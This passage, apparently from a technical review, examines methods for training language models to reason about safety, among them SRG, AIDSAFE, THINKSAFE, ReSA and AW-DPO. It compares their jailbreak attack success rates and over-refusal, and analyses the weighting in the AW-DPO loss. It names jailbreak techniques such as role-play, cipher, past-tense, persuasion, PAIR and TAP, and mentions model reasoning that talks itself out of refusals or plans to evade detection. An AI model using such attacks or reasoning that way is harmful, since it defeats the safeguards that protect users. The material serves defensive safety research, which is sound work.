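Two other research groups have compared reasoning with plain refusals more directly. Wang and colleagues, who found that refusal-trained models often give a safe answer if sampled enough times, explain the failures with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation. This theory deals with models that meet different data in use from the data they trained on. In simplified form, the bound is

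$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ is the error on unfamiliar attacks and $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the error on requests like those in training. The distance $d$ measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request internally, and $\lambda$ is error that training cannot remove. Refusal training brings $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ close to zero. But a stock refusal is so easy to learn that the model can rely on superficial cues. It then represents disguised requests that lack those cues very differently from plain ones, so $d$ remains large. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a large $d$ allows failures but does not prove that it causes them.

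Their remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), has GPT-4o write traces under instructions to reason in steps, reflect on those steps, and score their safety from 0 to 1. Each trace must end with a decision on how to reply, based on the score. Other models filter out traces that ignore the guidelines or don't lead to a refusal. As in deliberative alignment, the researchers then remove the guidelines and fine-tune on the remaining traces. The refusal-trained models were trained on the same harmful requests, paired with direct replies also written by GPT-4o. Both versions started from Llama 3.1 base models, and neither was trained on the four disguises below.

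| Attack | 8B, refusal training | 8B, SRG | 70B, refusal training | 70B, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful requests) | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak Chat (role-play prompts shared online) | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Self Cipher (a pretend code) | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Past Tense (the request as a question about history) | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasive Attack | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

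Averaged over the four disguises, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 16% for the smaller model and from 69% to 15% for the larger one. Plain requests left almost no room for improvement, which fits the idea that reasoning matters when the wording doesn't reveal the harm.

The two methods also responded differently to more data. Going from 800 harmful examples to 5,000 raised the refusal-trained 8B model's ASR from 84% to 92% on persuasion and from 31.5% to 45.5% on Jailbreak Chat. With SRG, ASR on persuasion fell from 72% to 44%. Harmful examples made up a smaller share of the larger dataset, so the extra refusals may not have caused the rise, but they clearly didn't teach the model to recognise harmful requests disguised in these ways.

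SRG did much worse against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. The ASR was 68% for the 8B model and 58% for the 70B model, compared with 96% and 94% with refusal training. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful attacks set up a fictional role or scenario, so they added a guideline about such roles before the prompts. This cut the ASR to 14% and 4%, while the refusal-trained models improved little or not at all. A model that has learned to reason can apparently use advice that a refusal-trained model can't. But the researchers wrote the guideline after seeing which attacks worked, so the lower figures don't measure resistance to attacks they hadn't anticipated.

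Wang and colleagues also tested SRG against two methods that involve no written reasoning. Representation rerouting (RR) trains a model so that harmful internal states lead to incoherent text or a refusal, and latent adversarial training (LAT) trains it to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its internal states. When all three methods were applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, persuasion attacks succeeded 26% of the time against SRG, 4% against RR and 2% against LAT. On Past Tense the figures were 6%, 2% and 2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to their narrow set of guidelines, which covered ways of reasoning but not topics such as a user's intent, and they expect the methods to combine well. They may be right, but for now the result means that written reasoning isn't necessary for robustness to these attacks, and in this test the other two methods worked better.

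The other comparison is Amazon's AIDSAFE, which Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues introduced in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). It writes the traces using several copies of Mixtral 8x22B, a general-purpose model with no special training in reasoning. One copy lists the possible intentions behind a request, and another drafts a trace and an answer under five short safety policies. Two copies then take turns correcting and extending the draft until they agree or reach the maximum number of rounds. A last copy removes repetition and anything deceptive or contrary to the policies.

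Kumarage and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones, after setting aside a tenth for evaluation. They compared the fine-tuned models with the starting models and with models conventionally fine-tuned on answers without reasoning traces. To test jailbreaks, they wrapped about 300 harmful prompts in 12 known templates, none of which appeared in training.

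| Model and test | Starting model | Conventional training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: safe responses to jailbreaks | 51.1% | 67.0% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-7B: harmless prompts not refused | 98.8% | 87.6% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B: general knowledge | 35.4% | 31.4% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: safe responses to jailbreaks | 72.8% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: harmless prompts not refused | 99.2% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
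| Qwen2.5-7B: general knowledge | 75.8% | 55.7% | 60.5% |

The gains on jailbreaks are large, but this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than those of Hu and Wang. The conventional models learned the answers in the original datasets, while the reasoning models learned new answers from Mixtral 8x22B. Conventional training made Qwen less safe and much worse at general knowledge, which suggests that some of the original answers were poor. Part of the reasoning models' advantage may therefore come from better answers. Qwen also refused more harmless prompts after reasoning training than after either alternative.

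Kumarage and colleagues also trained models on traces that Mixtral 8x22B wrote in a single pass, without the discussion. These models were about as safe but refused many more harmless prompts. Crude traces seem to be enough to make a model decline harmful requests, and more careful traces help mainly with requests that only look harmful.

### Whose reasoning to copy

Hu, Wang and Kumarage all took their traces from a more capable model than the one they trained. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested whether safer teachers produce safer students, using seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller models, of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as students. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not proportionally safer. The clearest effect of a weak teacher was on general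 ability. Traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher roughly halved the 14-billion-parameter student's score on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

The students still gave some unsafe answers, though inconsistently, whichever teacher they had. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight responses per prompt. For a good share of the prompts on which a student's single response had failed, more than half of the eight were safe. The failed responses still contained reasoning, but it didn't prevent the harmful answer.

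To find out where the unsafe responses came from, they compared each student with the same model before fine-tuning. They fed both models the same response and averaged the KL divergence between their predictions across its tokens. This measure had earlier shown that refusal training was shallow. The divergence was lower on unsafe responses, so on these the student still behaved much like the original model. The two models' internal states at the last token were also more alike when the response was unsafe, and this gave a clearer signal than the divergence.

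This suggests that one can pick safer responses by generating eight and keeping the one whose internal state has moved furthest from the old model's. On three jailbreak benchmarks, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by a relative 28% to 35%, but it also reduced general ability somewhat. It still lowered the ASR by 22% to 48% after a further stage of reinforcement learning, so that stage hadn't removed the problem.

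Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe answers to habits that the student keeps from its original model. This is plausible, but their measurements don't establish the cause. Fine-tuning trained the student to answer harmful requests with reasoned refusals, so any other response will look more like the original model's, whatever caused it. Either way, a student can learn to write safety reasoning without applying it reliably.

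In *THINKSAFE* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues have the model write its own traces instead of using a teacher's. For each harmful prompt, they add an instruction: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." They leave harmless prompts unchanged. They then remove unsafe responses with a safety classifier and train the model on the rest without the added instruction.

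The argument for doing this is that training should change the model as little as possible. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the probability that the classifier accepts one of them, and $p^{+}$ the same distribution restricted to accepted responses. For any other distribution $r$ over accepted responses, Lee and colleagues show that

$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

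Since $-\log \alpha$ is the same for every $r$, the closest acceptable target is $p^{+}$, the model's own accepted responses. A teacher that writes differently from the student increases the distance, even if the two are the same size. The result is exact only for harmless prompts, because the refusal instruction also changes what the model writes. A small distance does not guarantee safety or ability, so the method has to be judged by its test results.

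The results mostly favour training a model on its own reasoning traces rather than a teacher's. When Qwen3-8B was trained on its own traces, its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 35% to 9%, and its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 76% to 78%. Training it on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, raised the HarmBench rate to 41%. But for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on 1,000 carefully chosen teacher traces made the model safer than training on its own traces did.

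Lee and colleagues also tested a method that replaces the trace before every refusal with the same fixed text. This is close to a test of whether the content of the reasoning matters, although the training data also differed. On Qwen3-8B, it left the HarmBench rate at 24% and made the model refuse 38% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 1% for self-written traces. Fixed text can therefore teach a model to refuse, but apparently not to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar.

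In a stricter test, Lee and colleagues removed only the reasoning traces from the refusals in their dataset, with mixed results. Their combined score for harmful answers and over-refusal, where lower is better, worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% for a 7-billion-parameter distilled model but improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, for the smallest Qwen3 model. Models trained on the stripped data had to reason before answering harmless prompts but not before refusing harmful ones, and the researchers suspect that this switching itself hurt performance somewhat.

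Self-written traces have the same weakness as Hu and colleagues' rationales, because the instruction reveals the verdict before the model begins to reason. The method also assumes that the model has already learned enough about harm to explain a refusal when told to give one. Lee and colleagues accept that this may not hold for base models, the kind Hu and colleagues mostly trained.

### Answering first and checking afterwards

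A harmful request can be disguised, but an answer that would satisfy it usually reveals its purpose. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, ReSA, on this observation. In the trace, the model first summarises in a few sentences the answer it would give if safety were no concern. It then checks that summary against safety policies before writing a final answer or a refusal. For example, if a supposed negotiator in an elaborate story asks for help with "documents", the model might find the story convincing, but a summary that lists the steps for forging an identity card is easy to recognise as harmful.

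The training set has about 80,000 examples, including harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Most models won't draft harmful answers, so Cao and colleagues drafted them with a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Other general-purpose models wrote the summaries and the safety checks. Here too, the model that wrote each check was given the verdict. For a harmful request it received the policy that the answer broke, and for a harmless one it had to explain why no policy applied.

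The clearest test of generalisation is TAP, an attack that searches through many rewordings of a request and wasn't used to make the training data. It obtained harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 58% of the time. Fine-tuning on WildJailbreak's 262,000 examples, without the check, reduced this to 40%, and ReSA reduced it to 15%. ReSA models also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the starting models. A ReSA version trained only on WildJailbreak requests still beat ordinary fine-tuning on WildJailbreak, so the gain doesn't come only from seeing more kinds of attack.

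Cao and colleagues built their own version of deliberative alignment to compare with ReSA. Averaged over two attacks, it gave safe responses 90.0% of the time, against 93.3% for ReSA, with almost the same rate of over-refusal. The difference is small, especially given that the same team implemented both methods. This suggests that whether a model reasons about safety matters more than whether that reasoning starts from the request or from a draft answer.

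Fine-tuning required very little data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average safety score was 0.49 before training, 0.89 after training on 500 examples, and 0.94 after training on the full dataset. Since 500 examples are hardly enough to teach a model what is harmful, the model could probably already identify it, and training taught it to check. Wang and colleagues had concluded the same from their sampling experiment.

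By design, though, a ReSA trace can contain a sketch of the harmful answer. Cao and colleagues propose that companies hide this part from users, as many already do with reasoning. They also tried reinforcement learning that rewards safe summaries as well as safe final answers, which made both much safer. But when the summary is already safe, the check has little harm left to detect, so the model must be recognising harm earlier than the original argument implied.

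### The errors that remain

Hu and colleagues examined the responses that still counted as jailbroken after fine-tuning on rationales. In about 15% of them, the reasoning and the final answer didn't match: either the reasoning correctly identified the request as harmful but the answer gave the harmful help anyway, or the reasoning was wrong but the answer was safe. They designed AW-DPO with these mismatches in mind, and they think standard DPO handles the other 85% well enough.

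Other groups have also seen the failure in which sound reasoning is followed by a harmful answer. An early version of SRG scored the safety of its own reasoning at 0.0, the lowest possible, and then wrote the harmful answer. Wang and colleagues measured how much this kind of lapse matters by adding their guidelines one at a time, with a small training set and Jailbreak Chat prompts. Refusal training gave an ASR of 31.5%, and reasoning in steps barely lowered it, to 30.0%. Adding reflection and a safety score brought it down to 11.0%, and requiring the model to state a decision based on the score brought it to 4.5%. On these prompts, nearly all the benefit came from making the model judge its reasoning and act on the judgement. This would be expected from SFT, because the loss rewards a correct trace and a correct answer, but the model never sees an example of a mismatch between them.

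A preference pair can show the mismatch only if the rejected response contains it. When Kumarage and colleagues sampled responses from their fine-tuned Mistral model to build pairs for DPO, the chosen and rejected traces followed the safety policies about equally well, so the model could learn little about reasoning from them. They got sufficiently flawed traces only by having another model add misleading beliefs to the prompt, and they warn that this works less well on models with strong safety training.

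It is less clear why faulty reasoning with a safe answer should count as a failure. Hu and colleagues call a response jailbroken if any part of it, including the trace, contains harmful content. This rule makes sense if users can read the trace, because harmful instructions do the same damage there as in the answer. If the trace is hidden, the user sees only a safe answer and nobody is harmed. The rule also counts it as a failure when a ReSA model drafts a dangerous answer, recognises the danger and refuses, even though the model was trained to do this.

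A better reason to care about wrong reasoning in a hidden trace is that, even if the response does no harm itself, the model may fail on other prompts. If a model reaches the wrong conclusion about a request but still refuses it, the refusal didn't rest on that conclusion. The model may have reacted to a familiar phrase, which a new disguise could remove. One could test this by rewriting the requests that produced such responses and checking whether the refusals fail more often than refusals with sound reasoning.

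Harmful content is also an imperfect sign of faulty reasoning. A trace might decline a dangerous request for an irrelevant reason, such as the topic being impolite. That trace contains nothing harmful, so if the final answer is also safe, the response doesn't count as jailbroken and can't be among the 15%, even though its refusal is no better grounded than those in the 15%.

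## How the weighted objective is built and what it changes

AW-DPO uses preference pairs to further train the model that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4o's rationales. It uses a judge model's harmfulness scores to weight the losses on the reasoning and the final answer separately.

### Collecting and scoring the pairs

The fine-tuned model writes five responses to each disguised harmful prompt in WildJailbreak, using a sampling temperature of 0.7, which keeps them varied. GPT-4o then gives each response three harmfulness scores from 0 to 1: one for the prompt with the reasoning trace alone, one with the final answer alone, and one with both.

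The judge's instructions include a policy against helping with crime, serious physical harm or deception, followed by a scoring guide. A clear refusal gets 0. A score above 0.5 means the text contains clearly prohibited content or partly fulfils the request, and a score above 0.75 means full cooperation.

Two responses to the same prompt form a pair if their whole-response harm scores differ by more than 0.5. The less harmful one is the chosen response. Because scores run from 0 to 1, the chosen response always scores below 0.5 and the rejected one above it. In their appendix, Hu and colleagues reverse these labels and call responses below 0.5 "rejected". Training on pairs labelled that way would teach a model to prefer harmful responses, but their models became safer, so this is almost certainly a wording error.

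This procedure favours prompts that the model handles inconsistently. Suppose that each response is either safe or harmful, and that the model gives a harmful one with probability $p$. The chance that five responses include at least one of each is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

The chance of getting a pair is 94% when $p$ is 0.5, 41% when it is 0.1 and 5% when it is 0.01. It is also 5% when $p$ is 0.99, so a disguise that nearly always works rarely produces a pair. AW-DPO therefore mostly teaches the model to do reliably what it already does some of the time.

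WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which its developers included to discourage exaggerated caution. Hu and colleagues leave these prompts out, so no preference pair penalises the model for refusing a harmless request. At this stage, only what the model learned in earlier fine-tuning and the regularisation towards the reference model limit over-refusal.

### Two losses in place of one

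With $c$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer as before, a plus sign marks the chosen response and a minus sign the rejected one. The margin from standard DPO splits into a reasoning margin and an answer margin:

$$m_r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^- \mid x)}$$

$$m_a = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x, c^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid x, c^+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid x, c^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid x, c^-)}$$

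A program computes the log-probability of every token once, as in standard DPO. It then multiplies these values by a mask, a list of ones for the tokens in one segment and zeros for the rest, and adds up the results. Doing this with two masks gives both margins without running the model again. Training therefore takes about as long as standard DPO, and most of the extra work is in scoring the segments.

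The two margins add up to the old one, $m = m_r + m_a$. Standard DPO applies its loss to the sum. AW-DPO applies the same loss to each part and then adds the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AW-DPO}} = -\alpha\,\big[\,w_r \log \sigma(\beta m_r) + w_a \log \sigma(\beta m_a)\,\big]$$

The segment weights $w_r$ and $w_a$ come from the judge's scores. If $s_r$ is the score for the reasoning and $s_a$ the score for the answer, they are

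$$d_r = s_r^{+} - s_r^{-}, \qquad d_a = s_a^{+} - s_a^{-}$$

$$w_r = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a}, \qquad w_a = \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a}$$

A segment's loss gets more weight the more that segment contributes to the difference in harmfulness between the two responses. The weights always add up to one.

Hu and colleagues set both $\beta$ and the scaling factor $\alpha$ to 0.2. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for most models and $10^{-6}$ for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with $10^{-5}$ for the earlier fine-tuning on rationales. Training ran for three passes through the data on four GPUs.

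The paper's notation has a few ambiguities that anyone implementing the method has to resolve. The symbol $\gamma$ stands for both the 0.5 threshold on score differences and the coefficient called $\beta$ here. The symbol $w$ stands for both the masks, which are 0 or 1, and the segment weights, which can be any number. The formula for a segment's reward leaves out $\beta$. Taken literally, this would make $\beta$ equal to 1, and learning on a pair would fade at a margin one fifth as large as with the stated value of 0.2. The formula above assumes 0.2.

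### How this changes the gradient

For one pair, the gradient of the standard DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m_r + m_a)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta m_r + \nabla_\theta m_a\big]$$

A single factor, which depends on the total margin, scales the push on both segments. The AW-DPO gradient has a separate factor for each:

$$-\alpha\beta\,\big[\,w_r\,\sigma(-\beta m_r)\,\nabla_\theta m_r + w_a\,\sigma(-\beta m_a)\,\nabla_\theta m_a\,\big]$$

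Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, the reasoning margin is 20 and the answer margin is −2. The total margin is 18, so standard DPO barely updates the model on this pair. The table gives the factor that scales each segment's gradient, omitting the multipliers $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

| Segment | Standard DPO | Separate losses, before weighting | AW-DPO with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
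| Final answer | 0.027 | 0.599 | 0.479 |

With these weights, the training signal on the answer is about 18 times as strong in AW-DPO as in standard DPO. The loss is also higher. The standard DPO loss is 0.027, far below its starting value of 0.693, while the AW-DPO loss before scaling by $\alpha$ is 0.734, slightly above that starting value.

A reasoning margin of 20 requires only a small change per token in a long trace. If both traces have 200 tokens, the margin reaches 20 when each token in the chosen trace becomes about 5% more likely and each token in the rejected trace about 5% less likely. In a 20-token answer, each token's log-probability would have to change ten times as much to reach the same margin. With standard DPO, a long trace can therefore stop the model from learning on a short answer.

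However, this happens to each pair separately, so pairs with smaller total margins continue to train the model's answers, and what it learns from them may carry over to the others. Hu and colleagues don't report how the two margins changed during training, so it is unclear how often standard DPO stops learning on a pair whose answers are still in the wrong order.

AW-DPO would differ from standard DPO even if both weights were always 0.5. Standard DPO lets a large margin on one segment make up for a negative margin on the other, whereas with separate losses and positive weights, the total loss gets close to zero only if both margins are large. *HiPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason, also adds up separate DPO-like losses, one each for a rewritten query, the thinking steps and the answer. Hu and colleagues compare AW-DPO with standard DPO but not with equally weighted separate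 losses, so they can't tell whether a gain comes from separating the losses or from the judge's scores.

Separate losses also don't fully remove the longer segment's advantage. Early in training, when both factors are near one half, a long trace can still have more influence on the update than its weight suggests.

### Whether DPO already assigns credit

Standard DPO may not need separate scores for the reasoning and the final answer. The token-level analysis by Rafailov and colleagues, which uses an altered job-offer summary as an example, suggests that DPO could learn to recognise sound reasoning followed by a harmful answer even from verdicts on whole responses.

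Whether the model learns which segment was at fault depends on the data. If sound traces nearly always come with safe answers and faulty traces with harmful ones, a single verdict on each response isn't enough to identify the segment at fault. The model needs examples in which the two segments vary independently. These are probably scarce, since the two kinds of mismatch that AW-DPO targets made up only about 15% of the failures after fine-tuning. AW-DPO gets the information about each segment from the judge. The experiment with summaries was also a qualitative demonstration, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

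The same analysis raises a subtler problem for AW-DPO. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the ideal model from the DPO derivation gives to token number $t$, and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's probability for the same token. Then

$$\beta\,\big(\log p_t - \log p_t^{\text{ref}}\big) = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the token. $V_t$ is the value before the token and $V_{t+1}$ the value after it, where value means roughly how much reward the ideal model can still expect from that point on. Most of the values cancel when the terms are added up over a segment. Let $R$ be the total reward for a segment and $V(x,c)$ the value at the end of the trace. The ideal margins are then

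$$\beta m_r = \big[R(c^+) - R(c^-)\big] + \big[V(x,c^+) - V(x,c^-)\big]$$

$$\beta m_a = \big[R(a^+) - R(a^-)\big] - \big[V(x,c^+) - V(x,c^-)\big]$$

The value terms cancel in the total, so standard DPO doesn't need to include them. They don't cancel within a segment, because the two answers follow different traces. If a trace makes a safe answer likely, the trace gets credit for that, and the answer's margin is smaller by the same amount.

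Suppose the chosen trace makes a refusal almost certain and the rejected trace makes a harmful answer almost certain. Nearly all the credit then belongs to the traces, and the ideal answer margin is close to zero. AW-DPO would treat that small margin as an unlearned preference and keep trying to widen it whenever the answers have positive weight. So the separate losses don't just split the DPO loss into parts, and the argument that justifies DPO doesn't carry over to the answer loss.

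The extra training signal on the answers could still help safety, since it teaches the model to avoid a harmful answer even after bad reasoning. But it can also make the answer depend less on the reasoning. When a chosen response has faulty reasoning and a safe answer, the answer loss makes that safe answer more likely after the faulty reasoning. This is a drawback if refusals are meant to depend on a sound assessment of the request.

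### Working out the weights

The table shows the weights for six pairs. The first number in each pair of scores is for the reasoning and the second is for the answer.

| Chosen scores | Rejected scores | $d_r$ | $d_a$ | Reasoning weight | Answer weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
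| 0.6, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.9, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −8 | 9 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.7 | 8 | −7 |

The first three rows show AW-DPO working as intended. In the second row, the rejected response has sound reasoning and a harmful answer. Standard DPO would penalise both, while AW-DPO trains only on the answer. In the third, most of the harm is in the rejected reasoning, so AW-DPO puts most of the weight on the reasoning.

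In the fourth row, the chosen response has the safer answer but the more harmful reasoning. The reasoning weight is negative, which reverses the preference for that segment, so AW-DPO makes the less harmful rejected trace more likely relative to the chosen one.

A negative weight is an unsafe way to reverse a preference, though. An ordinary DPO loss can't go below zero. With a negative weight, the reasoning term becomes

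$$|w_r| \log \sigma(\beta m_r)$$

which has no lower limit. As $m_r$ falls, this term keeps falling, roughly in a straight line. The factor on the gradient also changes in the wrong direction. The right order now corresponds to a negative margin, and the factor grows from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.88 at −10 and 0.998 at −30. This term therefore lacks the brake that a shrinking factor gives ordinary DPO. The model can keep reducing the loss by making the chosen trace less and less likely, whatever text becomes more likely instead. The small learning rate and short training limit the damage.

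Swapping the two traces would avoid this. The loss term would then be $-|w_r| \log \sigma(-\beta m_r)$, which favours the same trace but levels off at zero once the model has learned the preference.

In the fifth row, the differences nearly cancel, and the weights grow to −8 and 9. One such pair can count as much as several ordinary ones. If the differences cancel exactly, for example +0.6 and −0.6, the formula divides by zero. This could plausibly happen because language models asked for a score between 0 and 1 tend to give round numbers.

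The sixth row is worse because AW-DPO would train the model towards the harmful trace in the chosen response and the harmful answer in the rejected one. Its answer scores differ from those in the fifth row by only 0.1 each, but that makes the sum of the differences positive and reverses the sign of both weights.

How often such cases arise depends on how the judge scores whole responses. If the whole-response score always equalled the higher of the two segment scores, the sixth case could never happen, because the gap of more than 0.5 would make the sum of the differences negative, though possibly close to zero. This scoring rule would fit the researchers' definition of a jailbroken response. It would also exclude the pairs in the last three rows, because their whole-response scores would be too close together. But GPT-4o scores the whole response separately and may overlook a harmful trace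 that ends in a refusal. Hu and colleagues don't report the distribution of the weights.

They also describe no clipping, which would force the weights to stay within a fixed range. They promised to release the full code once the paper was accepted, but it doesn't seem to be public, so it is unclear whether their program handles these cases. One simple repair is to divide by the sum of the absolute differences:

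$$w_k = \frac{-d_k}{|d_r| + |d_a|}, \qquad k \in \{r, a\}$$

This keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and always favours the less harmful version of each segment. The weights in the fifth row become −0.47 and 0.53, and those in the sixth become −0.53 and 0.47. The negative weights would still require a swap.

In *SHARPO*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use bounded segment weights in reinforcement learning for models that act over many steps. Each segment's weight multiplies the credit or blame that the whole attempt received. In their experiments, they clip this weight to between 0.8 and 1.2, and further adjustments for length can't make it negative. One unusual score therefore can't dominate an update or reverse its direction. But because the weights can only strengthen or weaken the credit or blame, the method could not reverse the preference for a harmful trace in an otherwise better response,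 which AW-DPO attempts to do in the fourth row.

### Why the scaling factor hardly matters

Hu and colleagues report that multiplying both weights by a scaling factor below 1 helps stabilise the loss. They tested four values of this factor on Llama-3.2-3B. General knowledge is measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Scaling factor | Average ASR on SORRY-Bench | General knowledge |
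|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69% | 49.43% |
| 0.1 | 0.57% | 48.09% |
| 0.2 | 0.58% | 48.52% |
| 0.5 | 0.62% | 48.98% |

The highest and lowest attack success rates differ by about 11 responses out of 9,240. Hu and colleagues conclude that AW-DPO is robust to the choice of scaling factor. This is true, but almost any loss should be similarly robust with the kind of optimiser most developers use for language models.

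An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's parameters. Adam, the most common one, keeps a running average $\hat{g}$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $\hat{v}$ of its square. Each step changes the parameter by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat{g}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by 0.2 multiplies both $\hat{g}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ by 0.2, so the step stays almost exactly the same. Changing $\beta$ is different, because $\beta$ is also inside the sigmoid and affects how quickly learning on a pair fades.

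Hu and colleagues don't name their optimiser, but their other results fit this explanation. With plain gradient descent, a tenfold increase in the scaling factor would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in the learning rate. When they raised the learning rate from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ on the same model, the average ASR fell from 6.70% to 0.58%. At $5 \times 10^{-6}$, it rose back to 6.93%, and the general knowledge score dropped to 26.09%, close to chance on a four-option test. The results were much more sensitive to the learning rate than to the scaling factor, which suggests that the optimiser adjusts for the size of the gradient.

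The scaling factor could still have a small effect through gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks any gradient above a set size. A smaller loss would trigger clipping less often. This might explain the reported gain in stability, but the test doesn't include a factor of 1, which would show what happens without scaling.

A constant factor also can't fix extreme weights, because it shrinks every pair's loss equally. A pair with weights of −8 and 9 keeps the same relative influence. With Adam, such a pair can also inflate the running average of squared gradients, which makes later steps smaller for a while. A more informative test would change the balance between reasoning and answer, for instance by comparing the judge's weights with equal weights or with weights shuffled between pairs.

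### How reliably a judge can score reasoning

To check the judge, Hu and colleagues paraphrased its instructions and compared the scores from the two versions. The changes in their example are slight, such as "automated safety assessor" instead of "safety classifier". The correlation between the scores was 0.91 for final answers, 0.67 for whole responses and 0.58 for reasoning traces, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

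They consider all three figures good enough to show consistent behaviour. This is reasonable for the answers, but the correlation of 0.58 for the reasoning means that one set of scores accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other, even though the traces are the same and the instructions mean the same thing. The correlation for the reasoning may be lower partly because those scores vary less, which lowers a correlation even if the typical error is no larger. Average differences between the two sets of scores would help to settle this.

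Reasoning is likely to be harder to score than the final answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), which concerns factual questions, argues that judging a chain of reasoning typically takes more ability than judging an answer, because the judge has to verify many intermediate steps. The scoring guide for AW-DPO also describes replies to a user, with categories such as refusing, redirecting and cooperating. It gives little indication of how to score a reasoning trace that discusses a crime in detail to explain why the model should not help.

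Hu and colleagues defend using GPT-4o by citing the agreement between judge models and people on SORRY-Bench. That agreement concerns whole responses, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o scores the reasoning on its own.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces. Four open reasoning models produced the traces, mostly while going along with a harmful request. Each sentence has one of 16 labels for its role. Some labels mark harmful roles, such as talking oneself out of a refusal or planning how to avoid detection. Others mark caution, such as noting a risk, or neutral text.

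GPT-4o chose the right label for 63% of the sentences, and its macro-F1 was 0.41. Macro-F1 is the average of each label's score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the model wrongly includes or misses fewer sentences. Rare labels count as much as common ones. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.56. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.64 after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data, so a small specialised judge might do better than a large general one.

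GPT-4o would probably do better at the task in AW-DPO than these figures suggest, because AW-DPO needs only one harmfulness score for the whole trace. Kakkar and colleagues found that broad distinctions were much easier. Linear probes on the reasoning models' internal states exceeded 0.85 when separating harmful sentences from the rest, but reached only 0.46 to 0.50 with all 16 labels. The models under test also labelled each sentence without taking the earlier reasoning into account. People labelled an initial set of 691 sentences, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset, so some of GPT-4o's apparent errors may be disagreements with another model.

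A sentence's role can depend on what comes after it, a finding that applies directly to AW-DPO. A warning that an activity is illegal is real caution if a refusal follows, but an empty disclaimer if harmful help follows. In AW-DPO, GPT-4o scores the reasoning from the prompt and the trace, without the final answer. If the harmful help appears only in the answer, GPT-4o may be unable to detect that the warning was empty. However, withholding the answer keeps the reasoning score from simply copying the answer's score.

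Errors in the reasoning score don't affect all pairs equally. In the first row of the table of weights, raising the rejected reasoning score from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the weights from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.33 and 0.67, which would probably make little difference. In the fourth row, raising the chosen reasoning score by only 0.1 changes them from −0.8 and 1.8 to −1.25 and 2.25. In general, a small error in $d_r$ changes the reasoning weight by about that error multiplied by

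$$\frac{d_a}{(d_r + d_a)^2}$$

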